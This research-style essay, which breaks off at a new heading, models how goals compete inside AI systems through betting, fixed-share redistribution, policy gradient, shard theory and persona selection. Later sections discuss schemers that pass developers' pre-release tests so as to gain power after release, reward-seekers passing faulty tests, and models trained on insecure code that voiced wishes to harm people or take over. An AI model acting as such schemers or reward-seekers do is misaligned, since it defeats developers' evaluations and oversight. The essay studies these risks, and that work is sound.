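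Whether a patient subagent's advantage over an impatient one is one-time depends on when the impatient one spends. If the impatient subagent spends half its wealth at once and then invests like its rival, its relative wealth halves and then stays constant. If it instead spends an extra 2% every round, its relative wealth keeps falling towards zero.

### Saving 99% against saving 97%

Take two subagents with the same beliefs. One saves 99% of its wealth each round and the other saves 97%, and each spends the rest on its own ends. The saver's wealth relative to the spender's grows by a factor of 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02, per round. If the saver starts with 1% of the total, the ratio has to rise from 1/99 to 99 before it holds 99%. That is a factor of 9,801, which takes

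ln(9,801) / ln(0.99/0.97) = 9.19 / 0.0204 ≈ 450 rounds.

| Round | Saver's wealth share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 118 | 10% |
| 225 | 50% |
| 333 | 90% |
| 450 | 99% |

The takeover is easy to miss at first because the saver still has less than 3% of the wealth after 50 rounds. If spending buys votes, the saver's influence lags about 54 rounds behind its wealth, because the spender spends three times as large a share of its wealth on votes.

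A goal that calls for a lot of spending can last if the subagent that holds it predicts better than its rival, by enough to make up for the spending. The spender would hold its position if it gained 0.0204 nats a round from its rival by betting. A bettor who knows that a coin lands heads 60% of the time has almost exactly this advantage over a rival who thinks the coin is fair.

Wealth shares also don't show total wealth. If the subagents began with 100 units in total and received no income, they would have about 0.011 units left after 450 rounds. The saver would own 99% of that remainder, but the spender would already have used nearly all of its initial 99 units to influence the system. The saver's larger share matters only if new income replaces what both subagents spend.

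### Risk, wishful thinking and the payment rule

A goal also determines how much risk a subagent accepts. Suppose two subagents with the same accurate beliefs must each put their whole balance into one of two plans every round. The safe plan multiplies the balance by 1.05, while the risky plan multiplies it by 1.5 or 0.7 with equal probability. A subagent that maximizes the expected square root of its balance chooses the risky plan, and one that maximizes the expected logarithm chooses the safe plan. One good and one bad result multiply the risk-taker's balance by 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 over two rounds, while the cautious subagent grows that much every round. The cautious subagent's wealth relative to the risk-taker's therefore typically doubles about every 28 rounds.

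A subagent can also lose by being too cautious. If the safe plan multiplied the balance by only 1.02, the risky plan would grow faster in the long run, but a sufficiently cautious subagent would still avoid it. Differences in caution don't affect survival in the complete markets that Blume and Easley analysed, but they can affect it in incomplete markets, and an internal economy that makes subagents choose between whole plans is closer to an incomplete market.

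Goals can distort beliefs too. A food subagent might expect to find food in the north on 80% of trips because it wants food to be there, when the true figure is 60%. Its wealth relative to an accurate rival's then falls by about 0.105 nats a trip, halving roughly every seven trips. A predator subagent that sees danger everywhere loses money for the same reason. Betting therefore favours subagents whose goals don't distort their beliefs, and those that stay out of markets on subjects they feel strongly about. In an incomplete market, optimism can still increase a subagent's wealth if it makes the subagent save more.

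The payment rule may favour some goals directly. For example, paying only for delivered food puts the nest subagent at a disadvantage to a rival whose goal is to deliver food. Easily measured goals have an advantage because a designer can pay for them promptly. The designer can easily count today's deliveries, but must wait until next year to learn whether the robot has left enough food for that year.

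If the economy rewards accuracy, a preference for predictable situations might seem profitable. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that an expert who wants to maximise predictive accuracy has an incentive to steer a decision-maker towards more predictable actions, even if the decision-maker would prefer to gamble.

Hudson proposes making several experts compete in a zero-sum game, where each gains only what the others lose. Two equally informed experts then earn nothing whichever action the decision-maker takes, so they have no reason to prefer the action with more predictable results. Betting markets also pay traders at one another's expense, so a subagent can't get rich just by making the world more predictable. It has to know something the others don't, so it can still profit from chaos that only it can predict.

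### What would count as spending inside a mind?

Patience helps a subagent only if it has a stock of influence that it can save or spend. Anna Salamon's *Ayn Rand’s model of “living money”; and an upside of burnout* (2024) suggests one candidate, credibility. In Salamon's toy model of willpower, a person's conscious, verbal planner spends credibility to get the rest of the mind to do things that seem pointless to it, and earns credibility back if the results satisfy the person's more basic needs. For example, the planner might spend credibility getting someone to go on a series of disappointing first dates, then regain more than it spent when one of them leads to a good relationship. In this model, burnout happens when the planner runs out of credibility and the rest of the mind stops following its suggestions.

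Salamon distinguishes planners that know they are making bets from those that have forgotten it, and compares the latter to a character in Ayn Rand's fiction who inherits a bank and lends to pitiable people unlikely to repay, until the bank fails. A planner with a fixed idea of what is "good" can use up its credibility in the same way. Its goal then loses influence because pursuing it brings in nothing that the rest of the mind values. Salamon adds that in real economies such money might instead grow through regulatory capture. The internal equivalent would be a subagent that votes itself an easy reward.

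A comment on the essay extends the model from one planner to many parts of the mind. A part whose suggestions often turn out badly loses its reputation with the others and can no longer make competitive bids.

The evidence is anecdotal, and Salamon considers the model incomplete, partly because it doesn't explain how the parts of a mind unite behind a long project. The model also fits failed bets better than deliberate consumption. When the planner chooses something the rest of the mind enjoys, it may regain its credibility at once, and a rewarded habit can grow stronger each time a person indulges it. If pursuing a goal uses up no influence, a mind has no equivalent of saving 99% of one's wealth rather than 97%.

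A more plausible cost is the food reward that the nest subagent misses while it makes the robot step out of the nest and back in. The size of this cost depends on what the economy pays for, so goals would win more by matching the source of reward than by being patient.

### Drift between equals

A goal can also come to dominate by luck, even if no subagent has an advantage. In the earlier example, two equally patient traders bet on a fair coin, one giving heads a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4. Each toss moves the logarithm of their wealth ratio up or down by 0.405, so the logarithm follows a random walk. Its typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of tosses, reaching about 4 after 100 tosses and 41 after 10,000.

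If the two traders start with equal wealth, the chance that both hold at least 1% of the total is about 73% after 100 tosses, 9% after 10,000 and 0.9% after a million. Neither trader is ever eliminated, but at almost any late moment one appears to be in complete control. Over a long run, there is also about a 41% chance that one trader has been ahead at least 90% of the time.

If these traders were subagents that bought votes with their wealth, the system would serve one goal for a very long time and then switch to the other, for reasons unrelated to either goal. Someone who watched it for thousands of rounds could easily conclude that its goal was stable when one subagent had only been lucky.

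Blume and Easley point out that when there are three possible outcomes, the surviving traders' beliefs may all lie to one side of the truth, and then even the average price over time stays far from it. Swings can also persist in incomplete markets. Blume and Easley cite a 2006 analysis by Becker and co-authors of a market that contains only money and one risky asset. If two or more traders survive in that market, each trader's consumption falls arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often.

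### Slow recovery after a change

A ruling subagent may stay in power long after its advantage has gone. Say that the foraging robot has lived for years in a place with few predators, and the predator subagent's wealth has shrunk to a millionth of the food subagent's. Predators then become common, and the predator subagent starts to gain 0.02 nats a round on its rival. To draw level it needs

ln(1,000,000) / 0.02 = 13.8 / 0.02 ≈ 690 rounds.

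For about 460 of those rounds it holds less than 1% of the wealth, so the robot's values barely move while predators keep attacking.

If a subagent's advantage in the new environment is the same size as its rival's advantage in the old one, it needs as long to recover as it took to decline. After losing 0.02 nats a round for 10,000 rounds, it would need another 10,000 to return to its starting position. A system that has spent a long time in one environment therefore keeps the values it formed there long after leaving. The dominant subagent can extend the delay if its wealth also lets it outbid better subagents or vote for rewards that suit it. If the economy deletes bankrupt subagents, their goals may not return at all.

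Large subagents are at a disadvantage when one subagent's spending benefits them all. Suppose that recharging the robot's battery costs 2% of all the wealth in the system and brings every subagent an income of 3% of its own wealth. A food subagent with 90% of the wealth gains by paying the full cost, but it grows by only 0.8% a round, while the predator subagent pays nothing and grows by 3%. The food subagent's share keeps falling until it reaches two thirds, where recharging costs it as much as it gains. This limits dominance only if the smaller subagents can't be made to contribute.

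### Losers who break the deal

Wealth determines which subagents control a system only while the losers accept the results. In a computer program, the code enforces the results, but parts of a mind may be able to obstruct one another regardless of their wealth. Garrabrant argues in *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority* that Kelly's rule is fair to a bettor's possible selves, but this argument applies before the coin toss. Afterwards only one of these selves exists, and if that self has lost, it has no reason to pay just because the rule was fair to the others.

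A subagent would rather break the deal when conflict would leave it with more than its current share. Suppose the food and predator subagents start with equal influence, and a series of lost bets cuts the predator subagent's share to 10%. If it can obstruct the system until they return to equal shares, and the conflict destroys 30% of what the system could have achieved, it ends up with half of the remaining 70%, which is 35% instead of 10%.

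The same reasoning applies to any subagent whose share falls below 35%, so betting can't give either of them lasting dominance unless wealth also lets the winner prevent obstruction. Subagents that foresaw the obstruction would refuse any bet that could push a subagent below 35%, because the winner could never collect. Burnout, as Salamon describes it, resembles this kind of refusal, since the planner can no longer get the rest of the mind to cooperate.

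### Collapse into a single ruler

Subagents may also agree to end a coalition by drawing lots once and letting the winner make all later decisions, instead of bargaining over each one. If two subagents each get a utility of 1 from their own favourite plan and 0 from the other's, a fair lottery is worth 0.5 to each, so both prefer it to a compromise worth 0.4. A coalition is therefore most likely to end this way when its members' goals are hardest to combine. The loser of the draw then has a strong incentive to obstruct the winner.

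Other subagents have some protection if the ruling subagent needs their skills. In Economy of Minds, a generalist lost ground to specialists, so a ruling subagent might have to go on paying specialists for their work. But it doesn't have to give them a say in the system's goals. A ruling food subagent could employ the predator subagent to watch for danger and still value safety only as a means of finding more food, so the system would lose its variety of goals even though it kept its variety of skills.

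### Sharing out wealth

Computer scientists who study prediction have a standard remedy for slow recovery. In *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998), the problem is to combine the forecasts of several experts when the best expert changes from time to time. Under the rule known as fixed share, every subagent gives away a fraction α of its wealth after each round, divided equally among the others. With N subagents, one whose share is w after the bets have paid out moves to

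(1 − α) · w + α · (1 − w)/(N − 1).

Even a subagent that has just lost everything receives a share of α/(N − 1).

If α is 0.1% and one of two subagents gains a steady 0.02 nats a round, the other's share settles near 5% instead of tending to zero. If the advantage then reverses, the poorer subagent catches up in about 120 rounds, compared with 690 when it starts from a millionth of its rival's wealth. The same transfers would save the subagent that spends 3% of its wealth a round, which would keep about 5% of the total however long the competition lasted.

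Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016), in *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret*, work out exactly what this can cost. They compare the system's total logarithmic loss with that of the best single expert over any stretch of T rounds. If the stretch begins after the first round, the system's extra loss in the worst case is

ln(N − 1) − ln α − (T − 1) · ln(1 − α).

The terms before the last one are the price of bringing back an expert that had lost everything. The last term is the price of continuing to give money to worse experts while the best one stays the same. For two subagents and a stretch of 1,000 rounds, the costs in nats are:

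| Fraction given away each round | Bringing back the best subagent | Continued giving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 105.3 | 107.6 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 1.0 | 7.9 |
| 0.0001% | 13.8 | 0.001 | 13.8 |

The best fraction is roughly one divided by the number of rounds between changes, so a designer has to guess how often the world will change. Adamskiy and colleagues also prove that no algorithm avoids this trade-off, because any algorithm's worst-case loss is at least as high as that of some version of fixed share.

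Herbster and Warmuth reduce the extra loss in a different way when the loss in each round can't exceed a fixed limit. Their algorithm's extra loss depends on the number of changes and on how well the best sequence of experts performs, but not on the length of the run. In this version, a subagent gives away more wealth after a large error than after a small one, so accurate subagents keep most of their wealth while the world stays the same.

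### Allowances and newcomers

In a pure prediction market, allowances and new entrants can amount to the same remedy. Adamskiy and colleagues consider a system that admits a fresh copy of every expert in each round, with a small starting weight. They also consider one that repeatedly restarts the whole competition from equal weights and lets the restarted versions compete with the older ones. Both make exactly the same predictions as fixed share with a fraction α that changes over time.

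If every copy enters with the same starting weight, its share of total wealth shrinks as the total grows. With two subagents, the share is 1/(2t) in round t, or 0.5% in round 100 and 0.05% in round 1,000. An allowance that is large early on therefore becomes negligible later, and the system responds more slowly to change. Allowances proportional to total wealth avoid this but waste more while the world is stable.

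Equal payments are wasteful if the same few conditions keep returning. Suppose a system has 100 subagents, but only a summer specialist and a winter specialist ever dominate. Under fixed share, the winter specialist gets 1/99 of what the summer specialist gives away. Splitting that money between the two specialists would give it half, which reduces the extra loss from switching back to it by ln(99/2), or about 3.9 nats. Mixing Past Posteriors, an algorithm that Bousquet and Warmuth published in 2002, uses past weights in this way. As a model of value formation, its drawback is that a goal with no past influence gets very little help.

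Entirely new subagents can bring in goals that the system has never had, while variants of the richest subagents only spread goals that are already dominant. A corrected version of a bankrupt subagent may keep the losing goal but have better instructions for pursuing it. Economy of Minds guarantees every newcomer a trial, including those with bad ideas.

The balance between adding and removing subagents is delicate. When Qi and colleagues raised the rent in their mathematics experiment, or raised or lowered the rewards, average accuracy fell from 43.9% to between 39.0% and 41.8%. The best run's accuracy fell from 57.0% to between 44.0% and 47.0%. Higher rent removes unsuccessful subagents sooner, but it can also bankrupt a useful one before its work earns a reward.

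### What redistribution protects

The guarantees for fixed share concern predictions, and a rule that improves predictions may not be good for values. A minimum income preserves every goal, including those of subagents that manipulate the economy. It also rewards splitting, because a subagent that divides into ten copies collects ten payments. And it discourages long plans, because a subagent that gives away 0.1% of its savings each round will have given away about half of them after 700 rounds.

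Restricting bets is an alternative to moving money afterwards. Blume and colleagues study borrowing limits and transaction costs as ways to protect traders whose beliefs differ. Smaller stakes can also stop wealth from drifting between equally accurate traders. In the fair coin example, this happens if both traders move their bets only a tenth of the way from the market price towards their own beliefs. When the trader who believes the probability is 0.6 holds nearly all the wealth, the price is close to 0.6, and the poorer trader, who believes it is 0.4, bets as if it were 0.58. That is closer than 0.6 to the true probability of 0.5, so the poorer trader now gains about 0.007 nats a toss on average, and neither trader can stay far ahead for long.

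The same restriction slows down a trader with accurate beliefs. Someone who knew that the coin was fair would gain on a rich trader who thought one side had a 0.6 chance only about a fifth as fast as with full stakes. Blume and Easley's proof that payoff functions don't affect survival also no longer applies when betting is restricted. A rule that protects goals from bad luck could therefore give attitudes to risk and saving habits more influence over which goals last.

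## Whether trained neural networks select this way

Every system described so far keeps a record of each subagent's wealth, which a neural network does not do. If heuristics or motivations inside a network compete, they do so through the changes training makes to its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour.

### What could play the part of wealth

The parts that might compete are cognitive patterns, which are computations inside a trained model that influence its behaviour, such as heuristics or motivations. A pattern's influence is the natural counterpart of wealth, and in principle a researcher can measure it by switching the pattern off and seeing how much the model's action probabilities change. For example, if a model normally takes a shortcut 90% of the time, but only 50% of the time with the pattern switched off, the relative entropy of the altered probabilities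 with respect to the normal ones is about 0.51 nats.

When two patterns can each produce the shortcut alone, switching off just one changes nothing. Each then seems to have no influence, although the pair has a lot, so influence in this sense isn't a share of a total.

Something closer to a wealth share exists if a model behaves like a mixture of complete policies. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, write such a model as

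π(y|x) = Σ wᵢ · πᵢ(y|x),

where πᵢ(y|x) is the probability that policy i gives response y to prompt x. The weights wᵢ sum to 1, and each is the probability that the model acts on that policy.

Neither measure shows that a network contains subagents with their own goals. *Selection processes for subagents* offers conjectures about why training might produce them. An animal that meets a predator of unknown strength may have no time to plan after judging how strong it is, so it helps to prepare to fight and to flee in parallel. Training may also find several small circuits, each serving one goal, more easily than one large circuit that serves them all. The essay suggests withholding a decisive fact from a network until its last layer to see whether the earlier layers prepare separate plans, but reports no results.

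### Three update rules

With wᵢ for trader i's wealth share, the rule for Kelly bettors is

wᵢ′ = wᵢ · pᵢ(o) / q(o),

where pᵢ(o) is the trader's probability for outcome o and q(o) is its price.

The replicator equation describes the share wᵢ of a population that follows strategy i. If the strategy's payoff is uᵢ and the population's average payoff is ū, then

dwᵢ/dt = wᵢ · (uᵢ − ū).

Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, note that the discrete-time version of replicator dynamics is the same as Hedge, a standard learning algorithm. Hedge multiplies each share by e^(η·uᵢ), where uᵢ is the payoff and η is the step size, then rescales the shares to sum to 1. Kelly's rule for wealth is Hedge with η = 1 and a payoff of ln pᵢ(o), the logarithm of the probability that subagent i gave to the outcome o. The multiplier is then pᵢ(o), and the rescaling divides by the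 market price, Σ wⱼ · pⱼ(o).

Gradient descent works on parameters instead of shares:

θ′ = θ − η · ∂L/∂θ,

where L is the error or, in reinforcement learning, minus the expected reward. Its effect on shares is easiest to see in a system with one adjustable score yᵢ per strategy. The softmax function turns scores into shares, wᵢ = e^(yᵢ) / Σ e^(yⱼ), and following the slope of the expected reward Σ wᵢ · uᵢ gives

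dyᵢ/dt = wᵢ · (uᵢ − ū).

Under the replicator equation, each strategy's logit yᵢ changes at a rate equal to the strategy's advantage, dyᵢ/dt = uᵢ − ū. Ordinary softmax policy gradient multiplies that advantage by the strategy's current share, so a good strategy that the system seldom uses spreads slowly.

Natural policy gradient removes the extra factor. It measures the size of a step by how much the action probabilities change rather than the parameters, and with a separate score for each strategy it reproduces the replicator equation exactly. The full calculation takes a lot of computation in a large network. The algorithm of Hennes and colleagues applies the correction only to the output scores and trains the rest of the network with ordinary gradients. Because the scores share parameters, training can't adjust each one independently, so the match is only approximate.

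The table compares the rules for two strategies whose payoffs differ by 1, where w is the better strategy's share.

| Rule | Growth rate of the log odds | Time from 1% to 50% | Time from 0.01% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator equation, natural policy gradient | 1 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| Ordinary softmax policy gradient | 2w(1 − w) | 54 | about 5,000 |

The difference is largest when a system has to change its behavior. In the earlier example, a predator subagent with a millionth of its rival's wealth needed about 690 rounds to catch up after predators returned. Under ordinary policy gradient with a step size of 1, the same recovery would take about 25 million rounds.

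Hennes and colleagues show the effect in a game in which a player wins by matching an opponent's choice of heads or tails. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. As they lengthened the game, Hedge's shortfall against the best fixed choice stayed nearly constant, while ordinary policy gradient's shortfall grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. When they added a third option that always lost, policy gradient's shortfall grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

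These formulas describe average updates, but training usually relies on sampled actions. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics with Capped* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that sampling affects the two rules differently. Under ordinary policy gradient, an action with a probability of 1% gets an update of normal size when the system tries it. The replicator-style rule has to make that update 100 times larger to get the average right, which makes learning much noisier. Under either rule, the system can't learn how good an action is if it never tries it.

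Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under ordinary policy gradient, too, among policies tied for the highest reward, one with a larger starting weight keeps increasing its lead. Suppose two policies earn a reward of 1 and start with weights of 40% and 20%, while a third earns nothing and starts with 40%. By the time the third has fallen to 1%, the first has 88% and the second only 11%. The replicator equation would leave them at 66% and 33%, as a market preserves the wealth ratio between equally successful traders. So a goal could come to dominate a network merely because it was somewhat more common at the start, without earning more reward or getting lucky.

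### No budget, no trade, no bankruptcy

These formulas leave out some differences between real networks and markets. One is that the total influence inside a network isn't fixed. A bettor's winnings are other bettors' losses, but a single training step can strengthen both a detector for food and a detector for predators. Only the output probabilities have to sum to 1.

A pattern also doesn't use up influence by acting, so it has nothing to save. Patience can help a motivation during training only by leading to actions that earn more reward, so motivations have no direct counterpart to Blume and Easley's survival index.

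Neural networks also assign credit differently. Instead of payments between subagents, they use backpropagation, which starts from the error and calculates, layer by layer, how a small change in each parameter would have altered it. No subagent has to estimate what control is worth, a Hyena has no payment to intercept, and a rich incumbent can't outbid a better rival. But gradients measure only the effects of small changes, so a pattern that would be very useful when complete but is useless when half built gets no credit along the way. A market, by contrast, can admit a newcomer with a finished plan.

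Subagents in a neural network are hard to separate because they share parameters. A trader that loses money in Kelly's market has less influence but keeps the same beliefs. A training step can change both a pattern's influence and its content, and can change other patterns too. If two patterns have strengths a·c and b·c, raising c to strengthen the useful one also strengthens the other. A motivation could therefore grow stronger because it shares parameters with a skill, even if it doesn't contribute to reward itself.

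Finally, neural networks have no equivalent of bankruptcy. Training can make a network very unlikely to act on a pattern while leaving the underlying computation largely intact, so the pattern may return when rewards change. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all parameters slightly at each step, resembles charging subagents rent. But it applies to parameters rather than to whole patterns, so an unused pattern may hardly weaken if it shares parameters with one in frequent use.

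### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 as an account of human values, and alignment researchers also apply it to trained networks. Their opening example is a baby who happens to drink some juice and finds it rewarding. The reward strengthens the computations that led to the drink, such as those for turning towards the juice pouch and grasping it. With repetition, these become a "shard", a group of computations that steers decisions in certain contexts, in this case when juice is nearby. As the child's model of the world improves, the shard can also affect plans to get juice that is out of sight.

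On this account, a person's values are the combined effect of many such shards. Reward shapes the shards, but they need not pursue reward. Someone who knows a drug would be intensely rewarding may avoid it because their existing shards weigh against a life organised around it. Early shards can therefore persist by affecting what the learner experiences next, and so which shards are strengthened by later rewards.

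This resembles incumbency advantage, except that the incumbent keeps its position by steering experience rather than by outbidding others. Shard theory has no equation for how shards combine or how quickly one displaces another. It gives reasons to expect several context-dependent motivations, but it doesn't show that the best predictor or the most patient shard would win.

### The behavioral selection model

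AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris published their behavioral selection model in December 2025. To predict what will drive an AI system, they ask which cognitive patterns cause behaviour that increases those patterns' own influence. A pattern is fit to the extent that it does this. They draw a causal graph that runs from the system's actions, through their effects on reward, to the patterns' influence after training.

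Consider a coding model whose reward depends on passing tests, a few of which are faulty. Passing even the faulty tests is the fittest behaviour, and Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motivation that can produce it:

- A fitness-seeker pursues reward, or influence itself.
- A schemer wants something in the distant future and seeks reward so that it will still have influence later.
- A kludge is a bundle of narrower motivations, such as passing tests in coding tasks and pleasing the grader in conversations.

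Reward can't distinguish between these motivations if they lead to the same actions, just as trade can't distinguish between goals that do. The motivations could still lead to very different behaviour after training, when a schemer might find a chance to gain power. Which one emerges depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors. These include the habits a model picked up from human text, any bias in training towards simple computations, and the disadvantage of slow reasoning. For instance, a kludge needs little reasoning in familiar situations, while a single general motivation also covers new ones.

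Developers select further among models by testing them before release. They could openly offer high reward for a harmful act and see whether the model accepts. A reward-seeker would accept, but a schemer, which seeks influence after release, would have a reason to refuse. Such tests can therefore remove crude reward-seekers but leave a competent schemer.

The model's main weakness is its simple picture of training as one selection process with a known target. Motivations may depend on the order of events during training. If early penalties stop a system from trying a shortcut, training may never discover a subtler version that would have been rewarded. Shard theory predicts this sort of dependence on history, which is hard to represent in a single causal graph.

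One reader thought the theory left out reflection, in which a capable system reasons about and revises its own motivations, and that this would be among the main influences on powerful AI. Another asked what happens if a system keeps learning after release. Mallen answered that one can choose a particular moment and ask which patterns have influence then. A third objected that companies also shape motivations with written descriptions of good character, which are hard to fit into a theory centred on reward. In a 2026 clarification, Mallen agreed that reflection might be the dominant cause. He also expects motivations to change during use as systems gain memory and exchange ideas, more as they do in human culture than in reinforcement learning.

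A mathematical toy model from 2026 shows how selection between motivations might depend on the variety of training tasks. In each environment, the system's expected reward is

p · r + (1 − p) · l,

where p is the probability that it reasons explicitly about how to get reward, r is its average reward when it does, and l is its average reward when it relies on skills specific to that environment. Policy gradient raises p while r exceeds l, but it raises l at the same time. If p starts very low, local skills usually close the gap before reward-seeking has spread.

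The result can change if reward-seeking carries over between environments and local skills don't. Suppose r stays at 0.9, l starts at 0.2, p and l learn at the same basic rate, and every increase in reward-seeking carries over in full. A system that starts by reasoning about reward 1% of the time then needs about 20 environments before the habit takes over, and one that starts at 0.1% needs about 180. In simulations with up to 10,000 environments, which differed in their starting skills and in how much they had in common, a rarer habit also needed more variety to take over. All these results depend on reward-seeking being useful and transferring well, which nobody has yet measured in a large training run.

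### The persona selection model

A language model may not need to build its motivations during reinforcement learning. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, researchers at Anthropic, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that it mostly selects from characters it learned in pre-training. To predict the huge body of text used in pre-training, a model has to represent the beliefs and aims of the people and fictional characters in it. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes when it talks to users.

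The competitors here are hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. In the strictest version, each training example is evidence, and the hypotheses gain or lose weight by Bayes' rule, the way Kelly bettors gain or lose wealth.

Suppose that a model assigns 95% probability to a well-meaning Assistant, 4% to a careless one and 1% to a malicious one. It is then trained on an example in which the Assistant slips a security flaw into a user's program without being asked. Suppose also that a well-meaning Assistant would do this with a probability of 0.1%, a careless one 5% and a malicious one 50%. After this single example, the probabilities of the three characters become 12%, 25% and 63%, which makes the malicious Assistant the most likely.

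Something similar happens in practice, though over many examples. Models trained to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, this broader change disappeared. The persona selection model explains both results. All three characters might comply with an explicit request, and an example that every hypothesis predicts equally well doesn't change their relative weights. A theory in which reward only strengthens specific skills would not easily explain why the wording of the request matters so much.

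Marks and colleagues think the strict version, in which training only chooses among existing characters, goes too far. They cite experiments in which small language models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message about a coin toss, where heads would lead to a pleasant probability question and tails to a request to help poison a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants of the message, the version without later training typically gave each side about half. Simply predicting the user's words would not favour the Assistant's preferred task, so the Assistant's preferences had apparently affected the rest of the model.

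A model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch characters whenever the conversation begins to flag. The whole system would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it. Similarly, the rule that allocates control in a market of subagents can give the system a goal that none of its members has.

The account works best when later training is short compared with pre-training and rewards behaviour that a plausible character would show. Marks and colleagues expect that much longer training could create goals outside any character, although they saw no obvious weakening of the account during 2025, when companies substantially expanded later training. If they are right, a goal's starting share comes mainly from the text a model was trained on, and later training often only has to select among goals that human authors have already described.

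### Competition inside a single network

Direct evidence of competition between a network's parts comes mainly from very small models. In 2024, Xiaoman Delores Ding and co-authors studied networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Such a network can represent the numbers as points on a circle, and circles with different frequencies give different ways to solve the problem. Many circles were present at the start, but only a few survived training. Those with strong initial signals and gradients were most likely to survive, and networks with more room for representations kept more circles.

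Ding and co-authors found that linear differential equations, inspired by ecologists' models of competing species, described the circles' growth well. This is selection inside one model under limited resources, and it favoured early strength as well as usefulness. But the circles are ways of calculating the same answer and have no goals, so the experiment can't show selection between goals.

Barzdukas and colleagues came closer to that by training two competing policies into Gemma 3 1B, a small language model. They used 1,500 sample answers to multiple-choice science questions, with each question labelled A or B. Half the answers came from a policy called Alice, which answered the questions labelled A and refused those labelled B. The other half came from Bob, which did the opposite. After this training, the model began its answers as Alice or as Bob about equally often.

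Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A then raised the probability of Alice to almost 1, although the reward depended only on correct answers. Accuracy on these questions rose from 40% to 63%. On the questions labelled B, it fell from 40% to zero, even though the questions were identical apart from the label. Training on B instead had the opposite effect. The model still had the knowledge to answer both sets, but training had changed which policy it acted on.

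A larger version had 20 policies, each answering three of six labels. Training on labels A, D and F led the model to adopt the only policy that answered all three. Nine of the other policies answered two of the rewarded labels and nine answered one, so they had also received reward, but less.

In a third version, the policies differed in the latest year for which they would answer questions. At first, the model mostly used the policy that stopped at 2024. Training on questions labelled 2025 raised the 2025 policy's share to 81%. Further training on 2026 questions raised the 2026 policy's share to 96%, although that policy had supplied only 5% of the original examples. Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero throughout. None of the installed policies answered those questions, and training did not produce one that did, just as a market without new entrants can only select among the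 subagents it already has.

The basic result held in other models, including one with 27 billion parameters. It was less clean when the policies differed in the language they reasoned in rather than in a stated name. A single set of parameters produces all the policies, but the experiments don't show that Alice and Bob are separate mechanisms within the model. A researcher put these policies there, so whether ordinary training creates such distinct policies is a separate question.

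### Selection among copies and populations

Two other studies from 2026 have explicit populations of agents, and their main results concern competition between those agents, not between parts of a network. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem each round, involving products of five-digit numbers. Every agent ran on the same unchanged model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and only their written instructions differed, as in Economy of Minds. Each agent started with 1,000 units and earned 100 for any answer. When agents went bankrupt, new ones replaced them, using altered copies of the most profitable agents' instructions.

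| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, round 25 | Output length, first round | Output length, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 500 for a wrong answer | 37% | 94% | 312 tokens | 443 tokens |
| Charge of 1 per token of output | 37% | 10% | 309 tokens | 160 tokens |
| Random replacement, no payments | 38% | 67% | 310 tokens | 383 tokens |

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The figures are averages over ten runs, and the changes under random replacement weren't statistically significant. The charge for output did not penalise errors, but accuracy collapsed because this model calculates better when it writes out its working. Even at the end, the average agent in that market was losing about 60 units a round, so selection favoured the agents that went broke most slowly. In eight of the ten runs, all the survivors descended from a single founder.

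The agents never learned the payment rules and received no feedback, so they couldn't have planned the outcome. The result supports the general point that selection rewarding one trait can also change another that relies on the same mechanisms. It isn't evidence about whether patterns inside Claude compete, because the model itself never changed.

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, study selection among copies of an agent that must choose between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. In their basic example, the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and good conduct in the rest. The rewarded action is the same for every copy, and copies that chose the other one leave no descendants. If a fraction f of the copies chooses the task and each successful copy leaves m copies, the population's long-run growth rate is

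ln m + 0.8 · ln f + 0.2 · ln(1 − f).

The population's long-run growth rate is highest when f, the probability that a copy chooses the task, is 0.8. This is Kelly's problem with copies in place of money, and the relative sizes of populations with different fixed values of f change exactly as the relative wealth of competing bettors does. A copy that follows the 80–20 mixture succeeds only 68% of the time, compared with 80% for one that always chooses the task. But a population in which every copy always chose the task would die out in the first generation that rewarded conduct.

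The advantage depends on all copies facing the same risk at once. If each copy's reward varied independently, always choosing the task would give the fastest growth. Reinforcement learning on a single network is closer to the independent case, because it averages reward over many separate attempts and a failed attempt doesn't eliminate the network.

Brennan and colleagues also trained small individual networks by gradient descent, in a simulated environment with 144 situations that differed in how often they rewarded the task. They examined only the networks' behaviour, not competition between parts of a network. Given the same experience, networks that learned to predict which action the environment would reward behaved in a Kelly-like way, while networks trained with REINFORCE, a basic form of policy gradient, moved towards always choosing the action rewarded more often. The best of the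 predicting networks, which kept practising on their whole history, ended only 0.0011 nats a generation short of the optimal growth rate. The REINFORCE networks fell short by more than 1 nat.

The networks also differed in how well they retained what they had learned. A trader's wealth summarizes its whole record in one number, but a network may overwrite what it learned earlier unless training repeats it. After 20,000 generations in the mixed environment, Brennan and colleagues moved the networks to one that rewarded only the task. In places where they had never before earned a reward for breaking the rule of conduct, predictors trained only on the newest observation broke it more than 97% of the time after three or four encounters with each situation. Predictors that kept training on their full history broke it 12% of the time after 21 encounters.

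## What could be read from inside such a system

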